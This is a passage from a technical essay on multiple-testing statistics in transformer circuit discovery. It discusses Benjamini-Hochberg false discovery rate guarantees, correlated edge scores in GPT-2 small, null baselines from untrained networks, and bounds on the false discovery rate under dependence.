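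*The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports a false discovery rate of at most 5% for each type of input. The false discovery rate is an average over repetitions of the analysis, but here every repetition returns the same 1,051 edges, because the weights are fixed and there are no prompts to sample. Retraining GPT-2 from new random weights would count as a repetition, but the new model's heads would not correspond one-to-one to the old ones, so a given edge would have no counterpart.

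The 5% has a more natural meaning under the two-group model. If each stratum mixes a large background group with a small exceptional one, at most about 5% of the selected edges should come from the background. This depends on the background being normally distributed out to about three standard deviations. If all 28,512 couplings instead came from a single heavier-tailed distribution, such as Student's t with three degrees of freedom, the same procedure would select about 560 edges even though there would be no exceptional group.

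The estimates are also less certain in small strata. The stratum that pairs first-layer heads with last-layer heads has only 144 pairs for each input. With 144 independent normal values, the MAD estimate of the spread has a standard error of about 10%. If the estimate is 10% too small, a background edge is about 2.6 times as likely to exceed a cut-off of three standard deviations.

It is also unclear whether exceptional edges are rare. The 3.7% selected is below Efron's limit of 10%, but the method could only find a small group because it took the bulk as its null. About nine in ten pairs differ from chance when compared with random rotations. Training has therefore changed the alignment of most pairs in the bulk, so a null result means that an edge is typical of a trained network, not that it carries nothing. For value inputs, the typical pair is less coupled than chance.

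Richard Wang recognises this limit for edges from the embedding. Nearly every head reads the embedding, so real connections are not rare there, and the study doesn't select any edges of that type.

Finally, the scores may not be independent, because many of them share a head. The write matrix of a first-layer head is used in 396 of them. The paper doesn't discuss this dependence, so it gives no reason to expect the guarantee to hold even if the fitted null were exact. The 1,051 edges are better understood as the most strongly coupled pairs of their kind than as a list with a known error rate.

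### An ablation check

The study also tested whether the selected edges connect heads that work together. A standard clustering algorithm divided the graph of selected edges into five communities. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The study had identified five of these heads by their behaviour, and all five were in the same community of 30 heads.

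To measure copying, Richard Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens. The induction gain is the drop in prediction error from the first block to the second. Wang then ablated groups of heads by fixing each head's output at its average, and compared each group with five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

| Ablated heads | Number | Gain lost | Median of controls | Highest control |
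|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| Induction heads only | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Community without induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Same, but also leaving L4H11 intact | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% |

The 72.9% is the most informative result because it excludes the heads whose role was already known. But it depends heavily on L4H11, a head that attends to the previous token and supplies information that induction heads need. Ablating the other 24 heads without L4H11 removes 13.5% of the gain, which is less than ablating one of the random control sets removed. Ablating L4H11 alone removes only 1.9%, so the large effect comes from ablating it together with the other heads.

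The results are less clear in some other models. In Pythia-2.8B, the community included 443 of the 1,024 heads, so the layer-matched controls had to include 222 of the community's heads. Those controls lost 90.5% of the gain, compared with 97.1% for the community and 2.9% for controls drawn only from outside it. In GPT-Neo, random sets of heads did almost as much damage as the community.

This experiment supports the grouping of heads in GPT-2 small, but it can't confirm a 5% error rate for edges. Ablating a head disables all its connections, whether or not BH selected them. A list with many false edges could give the same result if the algorithm still found a similar community. Patching selected and unselected edges on the same task would be a more direct test.

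### Untrained networks as the null

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond, because it did not correct for multiple comparisons. A correction such as BH removes false positives of this kind. The paper argues that interpretability also has a harder problem, because many methods find plausible structure in networks with random weights. These effects can be far from zero, so correcting for the number of tests doesn't remove them.

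In one experiment, probes (simple classifiers trained on a network's activations) had to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using activations from BERT, a 2018 language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies. Token embeddings already contain much of the information a probe needs, and random layers preserve it.

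The paper calculates p-values with the formula from the sign-flip test, but uses random networks instead of random sign patterns. To apply this to edges, a researcher would score the same edge in many untrained networks. With 100 networks, the smallest possible p-value would again be 1/101, which is far too large for BH on GPT-2 small.

Pooling edges would lower the smallest possible p-value. The heads within a layer of an untrained network are interchangeable, because their weights come from the same random distribution. For a given type of input, a researcher could therefore pool the 144 edges between the heads of two layers. A hundred networks would then supply 14,400 null scores, and the smallest p-value would be about 0.00007, which is small enough for BH to return a list of 46 edges. These p-values would only be approximate, because edges in the same network have correlated scores.

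A more serious difficulty is that an untrained network can't identify the indirect object. Its logits should depend very little on who is mentioned twice, so patching one of its edges would have almost no effect, and most edges in the trained model would probably beat this baseline. Beating it shows only that an edge changed during training, and measurements in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* suggest that most edges do. In Pythia-160m, about 3% of key-input pairs were at least two standard deviations above chance before training, rising to 61% after the first 1,000 of 143,000 training steps.

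The p-value is also designed to be valid when the whole network is drawn at random. But a null edge in GPT-2 small sits inside a trained network, and its patching effect passes through trained layers before reaching the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists alternatives to full randomisation, including using partly trained checkpoints and reinitialising one block at a time. Reinitialising a single block would come closer to the situation of a null edge, because the rest of the network stays trained.

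What a comparison with a randomised network tests depends on which parts are randomised. One experiment with Pythia-160m kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the later layers. A probe explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates of place names from the embeddings alone, about 38% after the random layers, and slightly more after the trained layers than from the embeddings. Comparing the probe only with guessing would have made the trained layers appear to add information that was already in their input.

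Comparison with a random network also cannot determine which of two redundant components belongs in a circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that when either component is enough to produce the behaviour, a circuit with only one of them is as small and as faithful as a circuit with only the other.

### Networks trained on something else

An untrained network is a weak comparison if training changes almost everything. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, R A and Honnavar (2026) therefore also used networks trained on different problems. They searched small networks trained to solve physics equations for internal features that follow quantities such as the steepness of a shock wave. For each equation, the null networks were five untrained networks and 15 trained on other equations. They counted a result only if it exceeded the 95th percentile of the null networks' results.

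Of 25 physical quantities, 13 passed with the best single feature and 16 with a probe on a whole layer. For the heat equation, which has a smooth solution, probes recovered the quantities almost perfectly from every network, including the untrained ones. For the Burgers equation, whose solution forms a shock, a probe explained 66% of the variance in one term of the equation, compared with a null threshold of 7%.

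Patil and colleagues found that shuffling was too weak a null. When they shuffled each quantity's values across points in space and time, all 25 real quantities easily beat the shuffled versions. The real quantities vary smoothly, and so do the activations of any network of this kind, trained or not. Shuffling destroys this smoothness, so passing the test doesn't show what training added. Efron found a related weakness in the breast cancer data, where shuffling the patients gave almost exactly the theoretical null even though the observed peak was much wider. Flipping the signs of circuit-edge scores is similarly limited because it only tests whether the mean effect is zero.

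Twenty null networks are too few for BH, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/21. With 25 quantities at q = 0.05, BH would select nothing unless at least 24 of them had that p-value. Patil and colleagues instead guarded against false positives by fixing five predictions before training networks on three new equations. All five held, with 23 of 24 individual checks passing. One of the five, a negative control, was that the size of the solution, which any network can represent, would not clearly beat the null.

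For circuits, the closest equivalent would be to compare an edge's score on indirect object identification with its scores on other tasks in the same model. This would select edges specific to the task, but it would also reject edges that matter for text in general, such as the one from the embedding to the first MLP block, which a working circuit may need.

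## Why the scores of different edges are correlated

The p-values of edges in a neural network are unlikely to meet BH's independence condition, whichever null hypothesis they come from. The scoring formula explains much of the correlation between two edges' scores, including its sign.

### Shared differences and shared gradients

On one pair of prompts, the EAP score of an edge from u to v is d(u) · g(v), where d(u) is the change in u's output from the clean prompt to the corrupted one and g(v) is the gradient at v's input. All edges leaving u have the same d(u), and all edges entering v have the same g(v).

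In GPT-2 small, edges start at 157 components and end at 445 inputs, so the 32,491 scores on each pair of prompts are computed from only 157 differences and 445 gradients. *Query Circuits* (2025) arranges edge scores in a matrix. If each row is a source and each column is a target, scores in the same row share a difference and scores in the same column share a gradient. For example, an edge from a first-layer head to the query input of a last-layer head shares its difference with 408 other edges and its gradient with 143 others.

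Only about 1.2% of edge pairs share a source or a target, but the other pairs can be correlated too. If one component feeds another, a larger change in the first tends to cause a larger change in the second. The gradients also depend on each other, because the gradient at an early component includes the effects of the later components it feeds.

EAP-IG only replaces g(v) with an average gradient, so its scores have the same structure. Exact patching has no gradient factor, but two edges leaving u still carry the same change in u's output.

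### Where the signs come from

Suppose for simplicity that each component's output is a single number. If the gradients are the same on every prompt and only d(u) varies, the covariance between two edges leaving u is

Cov = g(v) g(w) Var(d(u))

This is positive if patching either edge moves the logit difference in the same direction, and negative if one raises it and the other lowers it.

In indirect object identification, an S-inhibition head might feed both a name mover, which raises the correct name's logit, and a negative name mover, which lowers it. On prompts where the head's output changes a lot, patching its edge to the name mover would lower the logit difference more than usual, and patching its edge to the negative name mover would raise it more than usual. The scores of the two edges would therefore be negatively correlated.

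For two edges entering the same component v, suppose that the changes in the sources are constant and only the gradient varies. Then

Cov = d(u) d(w) Var(g(v))

which is positive if both sources push v's input in the same direction and negative if they oppose each other.

Real outputs in GPT-2 small are vectors of 768 numbers, so two targets may read different directions of the same output, and the changes along those directions may be unrelated. A shared factor therefore makes two edges' scores likely to be correlated but doesn't guarantee it.

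### An example with four prompts

Suppose components A and B both feed a target T.

| Prompt | d(A) | d(B) | g(T) | Score of A→T | Score of B→T | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The correlation between the two scores is 0.47. Both scores are high on prompts 2 and 3, where the output is more sensitive to T's input.

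If the gradient were 1 on every prompt, the scores would equal the changes in the second and third columns. The two scores would then add up to 0.5 on every prompt, so their correlation would be −1. The variation in the gradient outweighs this negative correlation. If B's output changed by the same amounts in the opposite direction, every score of B→T would change sign, and both correlations would too.

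### Scores that have to add up

A component's input is the sum of what all its sources write to the residual stream. The EAP scores of the edges entering T therefore have a fixed sum on each prompt:

Σ d(u) · g(T) = [x′(T) − x(T)] · g(T)

where x(T) and x′(T) are T's total input on the clean and corrupted prompts. The right-hand side is the EAP score for replacing the whole input at once. If it hardly varies between prompts, one edge's score can rise only if the others fall, as in the example with a constant gradient.

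The equation is exact only if the gradient is taken before the normalisation layer, which rescales the summed input before the component uses it. Measured patching effects may not be additive, because the rescaling depends on all the sources together and the component may respond non-linearly. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, warns that attribution scores may miss non-linear interactions and recommends checking the selected edges with real interventions.

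The CEAP scores that Wu and colleagues proposed satisfy a broader constraint. For any set of edges that is necessary and sufficient to produce the output, such as all the edges entering the logits, their scores add up to the total change in the metric between the corrupted and clean prompts.

These constraints force strong negative correlations only when few edges are involved. The average correlation between k scores with equal variances can't be below −1/(k − 1), because the variance of their sum can't be negative. It reaches this minimum when the sum is constant. The minimum is −1 for two edges but only −0.007 for the 144 edges entering the query input of a last-layer head. These constraints therefore matter most where a few edges account for most of the variation in a component's input.

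### More prompts leave the correlation unchanged

Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the scores of two edges on the ith pair of prompts, with standard deviations σₐ and σᵦ and correlation ρ. If the pairs of prompts are independent, the score of one edge on one pair is unrelated to the score of the other edge on a different pair. Only the n terms from matching pairs contribute to the covariance of the two means:

Cov(mean a, mean b) = (1/n²) Σ Cov(aᵢ, bᵢ) = ρσₐσᵦ / n

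The variances of the means are σₐ²/n and σᵦ²/n, so

Corr(mean a, mean b) = (ρσₐσᵦ / n) / (σₐσᵦ / n) = ρ

The correlation between the two mean scores doesn't depend on the number of prompts, n, because averaging divides both the variances and the covariance by n. If the four prompts in the table are equally common in the population, each score has a variance of 0.085 and their covariance is 0.04. With 100 prompts, the means each have a variance of 0.00085 and their covariance is 0.0004, so their correlation is 0.47. With 10,000 prompts, the variances and covariance are a hundred times smaller, but the correlation is still 0.47.

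More prompts make each edge's average score more accurate, but the errors in two edges' averages stay just as correlated. The test statistics have about the same correlation as these errors, because each statistic is a mean divided by its standard error. However, if a researcher adds prompts without adding templates, the correlation can move towards the correlation between the template averages.

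Scoring each edge on a separate sample of prompts would make the scores independent, but EAP could then no longer score all edges at once. At 100 prompts per edge, scoring GPT-2 small would take about 3.2 million prompts.

### Absolute values and two-sided tests

Most methods rank edges by absolute score to keep inhibitory edges, which lower the model's performance on the task. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) gives this reason explicitly, arguing that a complete explanation should include all the relevant edges, even harmful ones.

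A threshold of c on the absolute average keeps edges whose average is above c or below −c. The matching p-value must count both tails, so it is twice the one-sided p-value when the null distribution is symmetric.

Using a two-sided test also changes how the tests depend on each other. Suppose the averages of two null edges have equal variances and a correlation of −1, so that whenever one is unusually high, the other is equally low. A one-sided test for positive effects could select at most one of them, whereas a two-sided test would select both or neither. More generally, if the test statistics of two null edges have a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, their squares have a correlation of ρ². Correlations of 0.47 and −0.47 both become 0.22, so a negative correlation between the signed scores becomes a positive correlation between their magnitudes.

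A one-sided test would avoid this, but it would miss inhibitory edges. ACDC also misses them when it uses the logit difference as its metric. Removing an edge to a negative name mover raises the logit difference, so ACDC always removes the edge. Conmy and colleagues found no negative name movers at any threshold with this metric. KL divergence can detect them because it increases when the predictions move in either direction.

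Two-sided selection can also include too many inhibitory edges. Nikankin and colleagues found that this sometimes happened when they ranked edges by absolute score, and that it made circuits less faithful, so they reserved a minimum share of each circuit for positive edges. On validation data for indirect object identification in GPT-2, this lowered the CMD, the distance between the circuit's and the model's behaviour, from 0.041 to 0.022. But it helped in only three of six combinations of model and task, and the best share varied between them, so it also has to be chosen by hand.

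### In ACDC, the hypothesis depends on the order

In ACDC, an edge's effect depends on which edges the search has already removed, so its null hypothesis does too. A natural null hypothesis for an edge e is that removing e from the current graph H does not raise the average KL divergence. But the sampled prompts help determine H, so this hypothesis isn't fixed before the researcher looks at the data.

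Conmy and colleagues demonstrated the effect of order in a toy transformer with two attention heads and one MLP block. If x and y are the heads' outputs, the block computes

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Both heads output 1, which gives a result of 1. When ACDC sets x to 0, the result is still 1, so it removes that edge. When it then sets y to 0 as well, the result falls to 0, so it keeps the second edge. In the opposite order, it would keep the first edge and remove the second. Each edge is null if ACDC tests it first and non-null if ACDC tests it second.

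Order also mattered in a trained two-layer model. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, Conmy and colleagues got better results when they tested the heads within a layer in increasing order of index. The indices are arbitrary labels, so there is no reason in the model to prefer one order. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute differences between their circuits to the same kind of choice. When several edges can be removed individually but not all together, the search has to keep some of them, and small differences in the input can determine which ones.

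The p-value from an ordinary t-test assumes that the graph was chosen in advance, but ACDC chooses the graph using the same prompts that it uses to test each edge. Suppose that edge A happens to have an unusually small effect in the sample, so ACDC removes it. If edge B matters more without A, B's score is then higher partly because of which prompts were sampled.

The first test has a different problem because the search starts with the full model. The full model's KL divergence from itself is zero, so removing an edge cannot lower the divergence. The average increase is zero only if removing the edge leaves the predictions unchanged on every prompt. An edge whose small positive and negative effects cancel out on average would therefore not be null.

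*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) argues that estimates designed for a fixed sample can be misleading when researchers scan many candidates and refine their hypotheses as they go. It proposes anytime-valid inference, which remains valid when researchers check the results repeatedly and use them to decide when to stop. A simpler option is to run ACDC on one set of prompts and test the edges of the finished circuit on another. With suitable tests, this would give valid p-values for whether each edge matters within that circuit, but checking the edges in a different order or using a different first set of prompts could change which hypotheses are tested.

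### Measurements of the correlation

No one appears to have published measurements of how the scores of different edges correlate across prompts. Méloux and colleagues report how much each edge's score varies between prompts, but not whether different edges vary together. Sun correlates the ranking of all edges in Gemma-2-2B on one arithmetic task with their ranking on another, but these rankings can be nearly identical whether or not the edges' scores vary together from prompt to prompt.

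The closest evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who compared prompts by how much the model's behaviour changes between the clean and corrupted versions. On prompts with a larger total change, the highest-scoring edges accounted for a greater share of the total absolute score. This held in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M for every template they tried across three tasks. They conclude that the contributions of important edges grow more than those of other edges, which they call selective contribution scaling.

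Scaling of this kind would correlate edges that share no component. As a simple model, suppose edge e's score on prompt i is Mᵢwₑ, where Mᵢ is the size of the prompt's overall effect and wₑ is fixed for each edge. Two edges then have the covariance

Cov = wₐ wᵦ Var(M)

which is positive if their effects have the same sign and negative otherwise. An edge with a mean of zero has w = 0 in this model, so this mechanism mainly correlates edges that matter for the task. The shared differences and gradients can also correlate null edges.

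A researcher who stores every edge's score on every prompt could easily measure the correlations directly. With 1,000 independent prompts, the sample correlation between two unrelated scores would usually lie within about 0.06 of zero. GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs of edges, so some would show much larger correlations by chance. The most correlated pairs would therefore be less informative than a comparison of the average size of the correlation among pairs that share a source, pairs that share a target and pairs that share neither.

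## What correlation does to the false discovery guarantee

The proof that BH controls the false discovery rate for independent p-values requires a null edge's p-value to be independent of how many other edges BH selects. Correlation between edges breaks this condition. A null edge that tends to score high when BH selects many other edges makes up a smaller share of the selection than one that tends to score high when BH selects few. The effect on the false discovery rate therefore depends on the kind of correlation, and edge scores can be correlated positively or negatively.

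### Positive dependence

In 2001, Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that BH still controls the FDR if the p-values have positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS), where the subset is the null edges. The definition uses sets of outcomes that are increasing, which means that raising p-values never takes an outcome out of the set. For example, "BH selects at most ten edges" is an increasing set, because larger p-values can only shorten the list. Chi, Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Multiple testing under negative dependence*, define positive regression dependence for all p-values at once. PRDS makes the same demand only of the null ones: for every null edge i and every increasing set A,

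P(p-values in A | pᵢ ≤ x)

must not fall as x rises. Put differently, a small p-value at a null edge must never make large p-values elsewhere more likely.

As under independence, the proof adds up what each null edge contributes to the FDR. Let c(r) = rq/m be BH's limit for a list of r edges. Since a null p-value is below c(r) with probability rq/m, edge i's expected contribution is

Σ (1/r) P(pᵢ ≤ c(r) and R = r) = (q/m) Σ P(R = r | pᵢ ≤ c(r))

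with both sums running from r = 1 to m. Each probability on the right is a difference:

P(R ≤ r | pᵢ ≤ c(r)) − P(R ≤ r − 1 | pᵢ ≤ c(r))

The event R ≤ r − 1 is an increasing set, so under PRDS the second term is at least P(R ≤ r − 1 | pᵢ ≤ c(r − 1)). After this substitution, neighbouring terms cancel and the sum is at most 1. Each null edge therefore contributes at most q/m, and the FDR is at most qm₀/m, the same value as under independence.

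For one-sided tests with normally distributed statistics, PRDS holds if no null edge is negatively correlated with any other edge, as Lei (2026) explains in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* Correlations between two non-null edges don't matter. A single negative correlation involving a null edge breaks the condition, although the effect on the error rate can be tiny. Chi and colleagues cite a case with two negatively correlated null tests in which the error rate at the 0.05 level is about 0.0501.

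Two-sided tests, which circuit discovery needs to keep inhibitory edges, can violate PRDS even when every correlation is positive. Suppose a null edge has a correlation of 0.5 with an important edge whose test statistic averages 4, and the cut-off is 3.4 standard errors. When the null edge's statistic is 0, the important edge passes 76% of the time. When the null edge's statistic is 3, the important edge's statistic averages 5.5 and the edge passes 99% of the time. When the null edge's statistic is −3, the important edge's statistic averages 2.5 and the edge passes 15% of the time. Statistics of 3 and −3 give the same two-sided p-value, and at that p-value the important edge passes 57% of the time. The null edge is therefore more likely to look significant when the important edge doesn't pass. Some correlated two-sided tests satisfy PRDS, but a researcher can't assume it for the edges of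 a circuit.

### Protection against any dependence

Benjamini and Yekutieli also found the most that dependence of any kind can do. Divide the range of p-values that BH can accept into m intervals of width q/m. If BH selects a null edge whose p-value lies in the jth interval, the list must contain at least j edges, so this edge's share of the list is at most 1/j. Its p-value falls into each interval with probability q/m. Its expected contribution is therefore at most

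(q/m)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m)

The sum in brackets is the harmonic number Hₘ, which is close to log m + 0.58. The FDR of BH can therefore be as high as qHₘ if all or nearly all edges are null. The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure (BY) compensates by running BH at level q/Hₘ.

For the 28,512 connections between attention heads in GPT-2 small, the harmonic number is about 10.8, so BY lowers q from 0.05 to 0.0046. For the ten p-values in the earlier example, the harmonic number is 2.93, so the level falls to 0.017 and the limits rise in steps of 0.0017. The smallest p-value, 0.0002, is within the first limit, but the second, 0.004, is above its limit of 0.0034, and no later p-value is within its own limit. BY therefore keeps one edge, whereas BH kept five and Bonferroni kept two.

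BY can be stricter than Bonferroni because its p-value limit for a list of one edge is Bonferroni's divided by Hₘ. With all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, BY becomes more lenient than Bonferroni once the list has at least 11 edges. For a list of 400, BY's cut-off is about 4.0 standard errors, compared with 3.4 for BH. An edge whose expected statistic is at the BH cut-off would need nearly 40% more prompts to reach BY's. Chi and colleagues write that they have rarely seen BY used, because it loses so much power.

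The worst case requires that whenever a null edge's p-value lands in the jth interval, exactly j − 1 other edges have p-values small enough to bring the null edge onto the list. Shang and Guo (2026) point out in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure* that the distributions known to do this are far from normal. Edge scores averaged over many independent prompts are approximately normal, so for circuits it is more relevant how much correlation can raise the false discovery rate when the test statistics are normal.

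### A counterexample for two-sided tests

Correlation can push the FDR of Benjamini-Hochberg above q, even for two-sided normal tests. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, July 2026) gives an example whose FDR exceeds 0.0104 at q = 0.01 when the number of tests is large enough. This disproved the conjecture that the FDR never exceeds q for such tests, which several papers had stated and many statisticians had believed for about twenty years. Earlier simulations with many correlation patterns had found no FDR above q.

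The AI model GPT-5.6 Pro found the example after Dobriban gave it only the mathematical definition of BH and asked it to prove or disprove the conjecture. In about 90 minutes, it produced the example, a proof and code to verify the numerical part. Dobriban then checked the argument.

In the example, one standard normal random variable Z shifts all the test statistics, and each statistic also has independent noise that brings its variance to 1.

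| Group | Share of tests | Mean | Shift due to Z | Mean when Z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 96% | 0 | +0.3Z | 0.9 |
| Weaker effects | 1% | 2.4 | −0.3Z | 1.5 |
| Stronger effects | 3% | 4.4 | −0.72Z | 2.24 |

When Z is large and positive, the null statistics move away from zero while the real effects move towards it. More null tests and fewer real ones then look significant, so the share of false discoveries rises sharply.

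When Z is fixed, the statistics are independent, so with enough tests BH's cut-off settles within a range that can be calculated. The proof divides the values of Z from −5 to 5 into 1,000 bins and uses interval arithmetic, which accounts for every rounding error, to find a lower bound on the false discovery proportion in each bin. The average of these bounds is just above 0.0104.

Switching the signs of all the real effects makes every correlation in the example positive without changing any two-sided p-value. Positive correlations therefore don't guarantee false discovery rate control for two-sided tests the way they do for one-sided tests.

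The violation is small. In *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, Sun (2026, not the Sun who studied circuit stability) calculated that the FDR in this example approaches 0.0116 as the number of tests grows. In a simulation with 20,000 tests, it was only 0.0102. All of the excess came from the 6% of cases in which Z was above 1.5. In the other 94%, BH made fewer false discoveries than it would with independent tests.

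### How far the rate can rise

Lei next asked how bad the worst case could be, allowing any number of tests, any effects and any correlations. For small q, the FDR of two-sided tests can reach at least about

q√log(1/q) / (2√π) + 0.65q

and that of one-sided tests at least about

q√log(1/q) / √π + 0.5q

At q = 0.05, these approximations give 0.057 and 0.074. The exact lower bounds, which include the terms the approximations leave out, are somewhat higher.

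| q | Two-sided tests | One-sided tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0136 | 0.0183 |
| 0.05 | 0.0629 | 0.0810 |
| 0.10 | 0.1209 | 0.1516 |
| 0.20 | 0.2314 | 0.2796 |

Because of the square root, the ratio of the FDR to q grows without limit as q shrinks, so no fixed correction factor works at every level. But the ratio grows so slowly that, by the approximation above, the bound for two-sided tests would reach 2q only at a q of about 10⁻¹⁰.

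Lei's examples also use one common factor. In the two-sided example for q = 0.05, the false discovery proportion is about 5% when the factor is above −1, as it is in 84% of analyses. The proportion rises as the factor falls below −1, and nearly every discovery is false once the factor is below about −2.7, which happens in roughly 0.3% of analyses. The one-sided example combines positive correlations among null tests with negative correlations between null tests and real effects. Edges could have the same pattern if they share a source but push the logit difference in different directions.

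These are lower bounds on the worst case. For an upper bound, Wei (2026), in *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence*, proved in November that

FDR ≤ u(1 + log(1/u)), with u = eqm₀/m

for two-sided tests, where e is 2.718 and u is less than 1. For one-sided tests, u is twice as large. The bound doesn't depend on the number of tests. It requires only the null statistics to be jointly normal, so the scores of edges that matter can have any distribution and any relation to the null ones.

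BY's bound grows with the number of tests because it adds up a separate risk for each possible length of the list. Wei avoids this by considering all cut-offs together. For each cut-off s, Wei divides the share of null p-values below t by t, then averages this ratio over all t up to s. The average has an expected value of 1, and Wei proves that the probability that it reaches h for at least one s is at most 1/h, whatever the correlations.

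The table compares the available upper bounds on the FDR for two-sided tests on all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, assuming that nearly all are null. The last column gives the BH level needed to guarantee an FDR of at most 0.05.

| Condition on the p-values | Highest possible FDR at q = 0.05 | Level for an FDR of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent or PRDS | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Null statistics jointly normal (Wei) | 0.41 | 0.0032 |
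| Valid, with any dependence (BY) | 0.55 | 0.0046 |

Wei's bound is the lower of the last two at q = 0.05, but BY allows the higher level in the last column. This is because the factor by which Wei's bound exceeds q grows as q falls, from about 8 at q = 0.05 to more than 14 at 0.0046, while BY's factor stays at 11. For a target of 0.05, Wei's bound allows a higher level than BY only beyond about 3.4 million edges. CodeLlama-13B, with 3.87 million, is just past this point, and both methods give a level of about 0.0032. For a model the size of GPT-2 small, assuming normality does not allow a more lenient cut-off than BY.

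For two-sided normal tests at q = 0.05, the known bounds place the worst possible FDR between 0.063 and 0.41. Lei conjectures that for small q the worst case is close to the formula behind the lower bound, and reports that neither Lei nor the model GPT-5.6 Sol could disprove this. Lei proved that the conjecture holds to leading order when one common factor accounts for all the correlation, and Wei proved the same for any fixed number of factors. But these results describe the limit as q approaches zero, so they don't give a numerical guarantee at q = 0.05.

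### Which conditions edges meet

Several other bounds assume a particular pattern of correlation. Shang and Guo place the tests in a sequence and assume that correlations shrink with distance. In one of their settings, the correlation can't exceed about 0.06 between neighbours or about 0.003 between tests 400 places apart. Even then, their bound at q = 0.05 is 14.6q if all hypotheses are null, which is worse than BY's for GPT-2 small. Edges also have no natural sequence. An edge from a first-layer head shares its source with several hundred others, and no ordering could keep them all far apart.

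If all correlations are zero or negative and every hypothesis is null, the bounds are much tighter. Chi and colleagues proved a limit of 0.056 at q = 0.05, and *On the false discovery rate of one-sided p-values under Gaussian dependence* (Lyu and Wang, 2026) lowered it to 0.0515 for one-sided normal tests. But thousands of edges can't all be strongly negatively correlated with each other, and edges that share a gradient will often be positively correlated.

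Lyu and Wang also studied one-sided tests in which every null statistic equals either Z or −Z for a single factor Z. The FDR can then rise to at most about 1.13q, however many tests there are. With seven or fewer tests, it can't exceed q. The increase is modest even though this correlation is more extreme than edges are likely to have.

Joint normality is the most realistic of these assumptions for edges, provided there are many independent prompts. As with the t-test, the normal approximation is least accurate far out in the tail, where BH's cut-off lies. Wei also assumes that the variances are known, but researchers estimate them from the sample.

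The factor-model results also require that a few common factors account for the correlations, and no one appears to have checked this for edge scores. For now, BY is the only one of these procedures whose dependence conditions certainly hold for edges, and it still needs valid p-values.

### Why the average usually holds up

In practice, the FDR of BH rarely strays far from its level when tests are correlated, and Sun gives an explanation. Let t be the cut-off that BH chooses and G(t) the share of null p-values at or below it in this particular sample. Then

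FDP = q × (m₀/m) × G(t)/t

This follows from BH's rule and holds for any kind of dependence. Suppose nearly all edges are null, BH sets its cut-off at 0.001, and 0.2% of the null p-values in the sample fall below it. That is twice the expected 0.1%, so the false discovery proportion is 2q.

At a cut-off fixed in advance, the average of G(t)/t is exactly 1, because expected values add regardless of correlation. Correlation can therefore change the FDR only by linking the cut-off to the excess of small null p-values. This link is often helpful. When correlated noise spreads out the null statistics, more of them pass, so BH moves to a more lenient cut-off. The excess is smaller there because widening a bell curve has its largest relative effect far out in the tail.

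Sun calculated that weak correlations between null tests, with a root-mean-square of 0.1, typically move the FDR by about 1% of its value under independence. In a simulation of 10,000 tests, of which 10% had real effects in random directions, the change was too small to distinguish from zero.

Two conditions of this analysis are doubtful for circuits. It assumes that BH selects a substantial share of the hypotheses, but a circuit may contain only 1% of the edges. The average is also most stable when the real effects are unrelated to the pattern of correlation, as in simulations that assign effects to tests at random. They are related in Dobriban's example, where one factor moves the null statistics outwards and the real effects inwards. Sun notes that such an alignment in gene data would require the signs of the effects to match groups of genes that vary together. In a neural network, the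 same components determine both an edge's effect and its correlations with other edges, so such an alignment seems more plausible than under random assignment, though nobody has measured whether it occurs.

Wei gives an example that looks more like a sparse circuit. It has 199 null tests with pairwise correlations of 0.09, and one strong effect with a correlation of −0.3 with each null test. The FDR of two-sided tests is 0.994q at q = 0.05 and 1.003q at q = 0.005. BH therefore exceeds the target FDR at the lower level, but by too little to matter to anyone reading the list.

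### Why a single list can still be bad

The larger problem is how much the false discovery proportion varies around its average. Suppose 30,000 null edges have normal test statistics, and one common factor F gives every pair a correlation of 0.5:

statistic = √0.5 × F + √0.5 × independent noise

F has a standard normal distribution and takes one value per sample of prompts. A null edge passes a one-sided cut-off of 3 standard errors with probability 0.00135, so about 40 pass on average. But when F is 0, the noise must exceed 4.24 of its standard deviations for an edge to pass, and the expected number of false edges is 0.3. When F is 2, the noise has to exceed only 2.24, and the expected number is about 370. The count is above 40 in only about 11% of samples, and those samples account for most of that average.

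The table shows how adding 400 real edges that always pass changes the list under the fixed cut-off and under BH at q = 0.05.

| F | Samples with a higher F | False edges, cut-off at 3 | False edges, BH | Share of BH's list that is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 16% | 18 | 6 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 370 | 330 | 45% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3,200 | about 20,000 | 98% |

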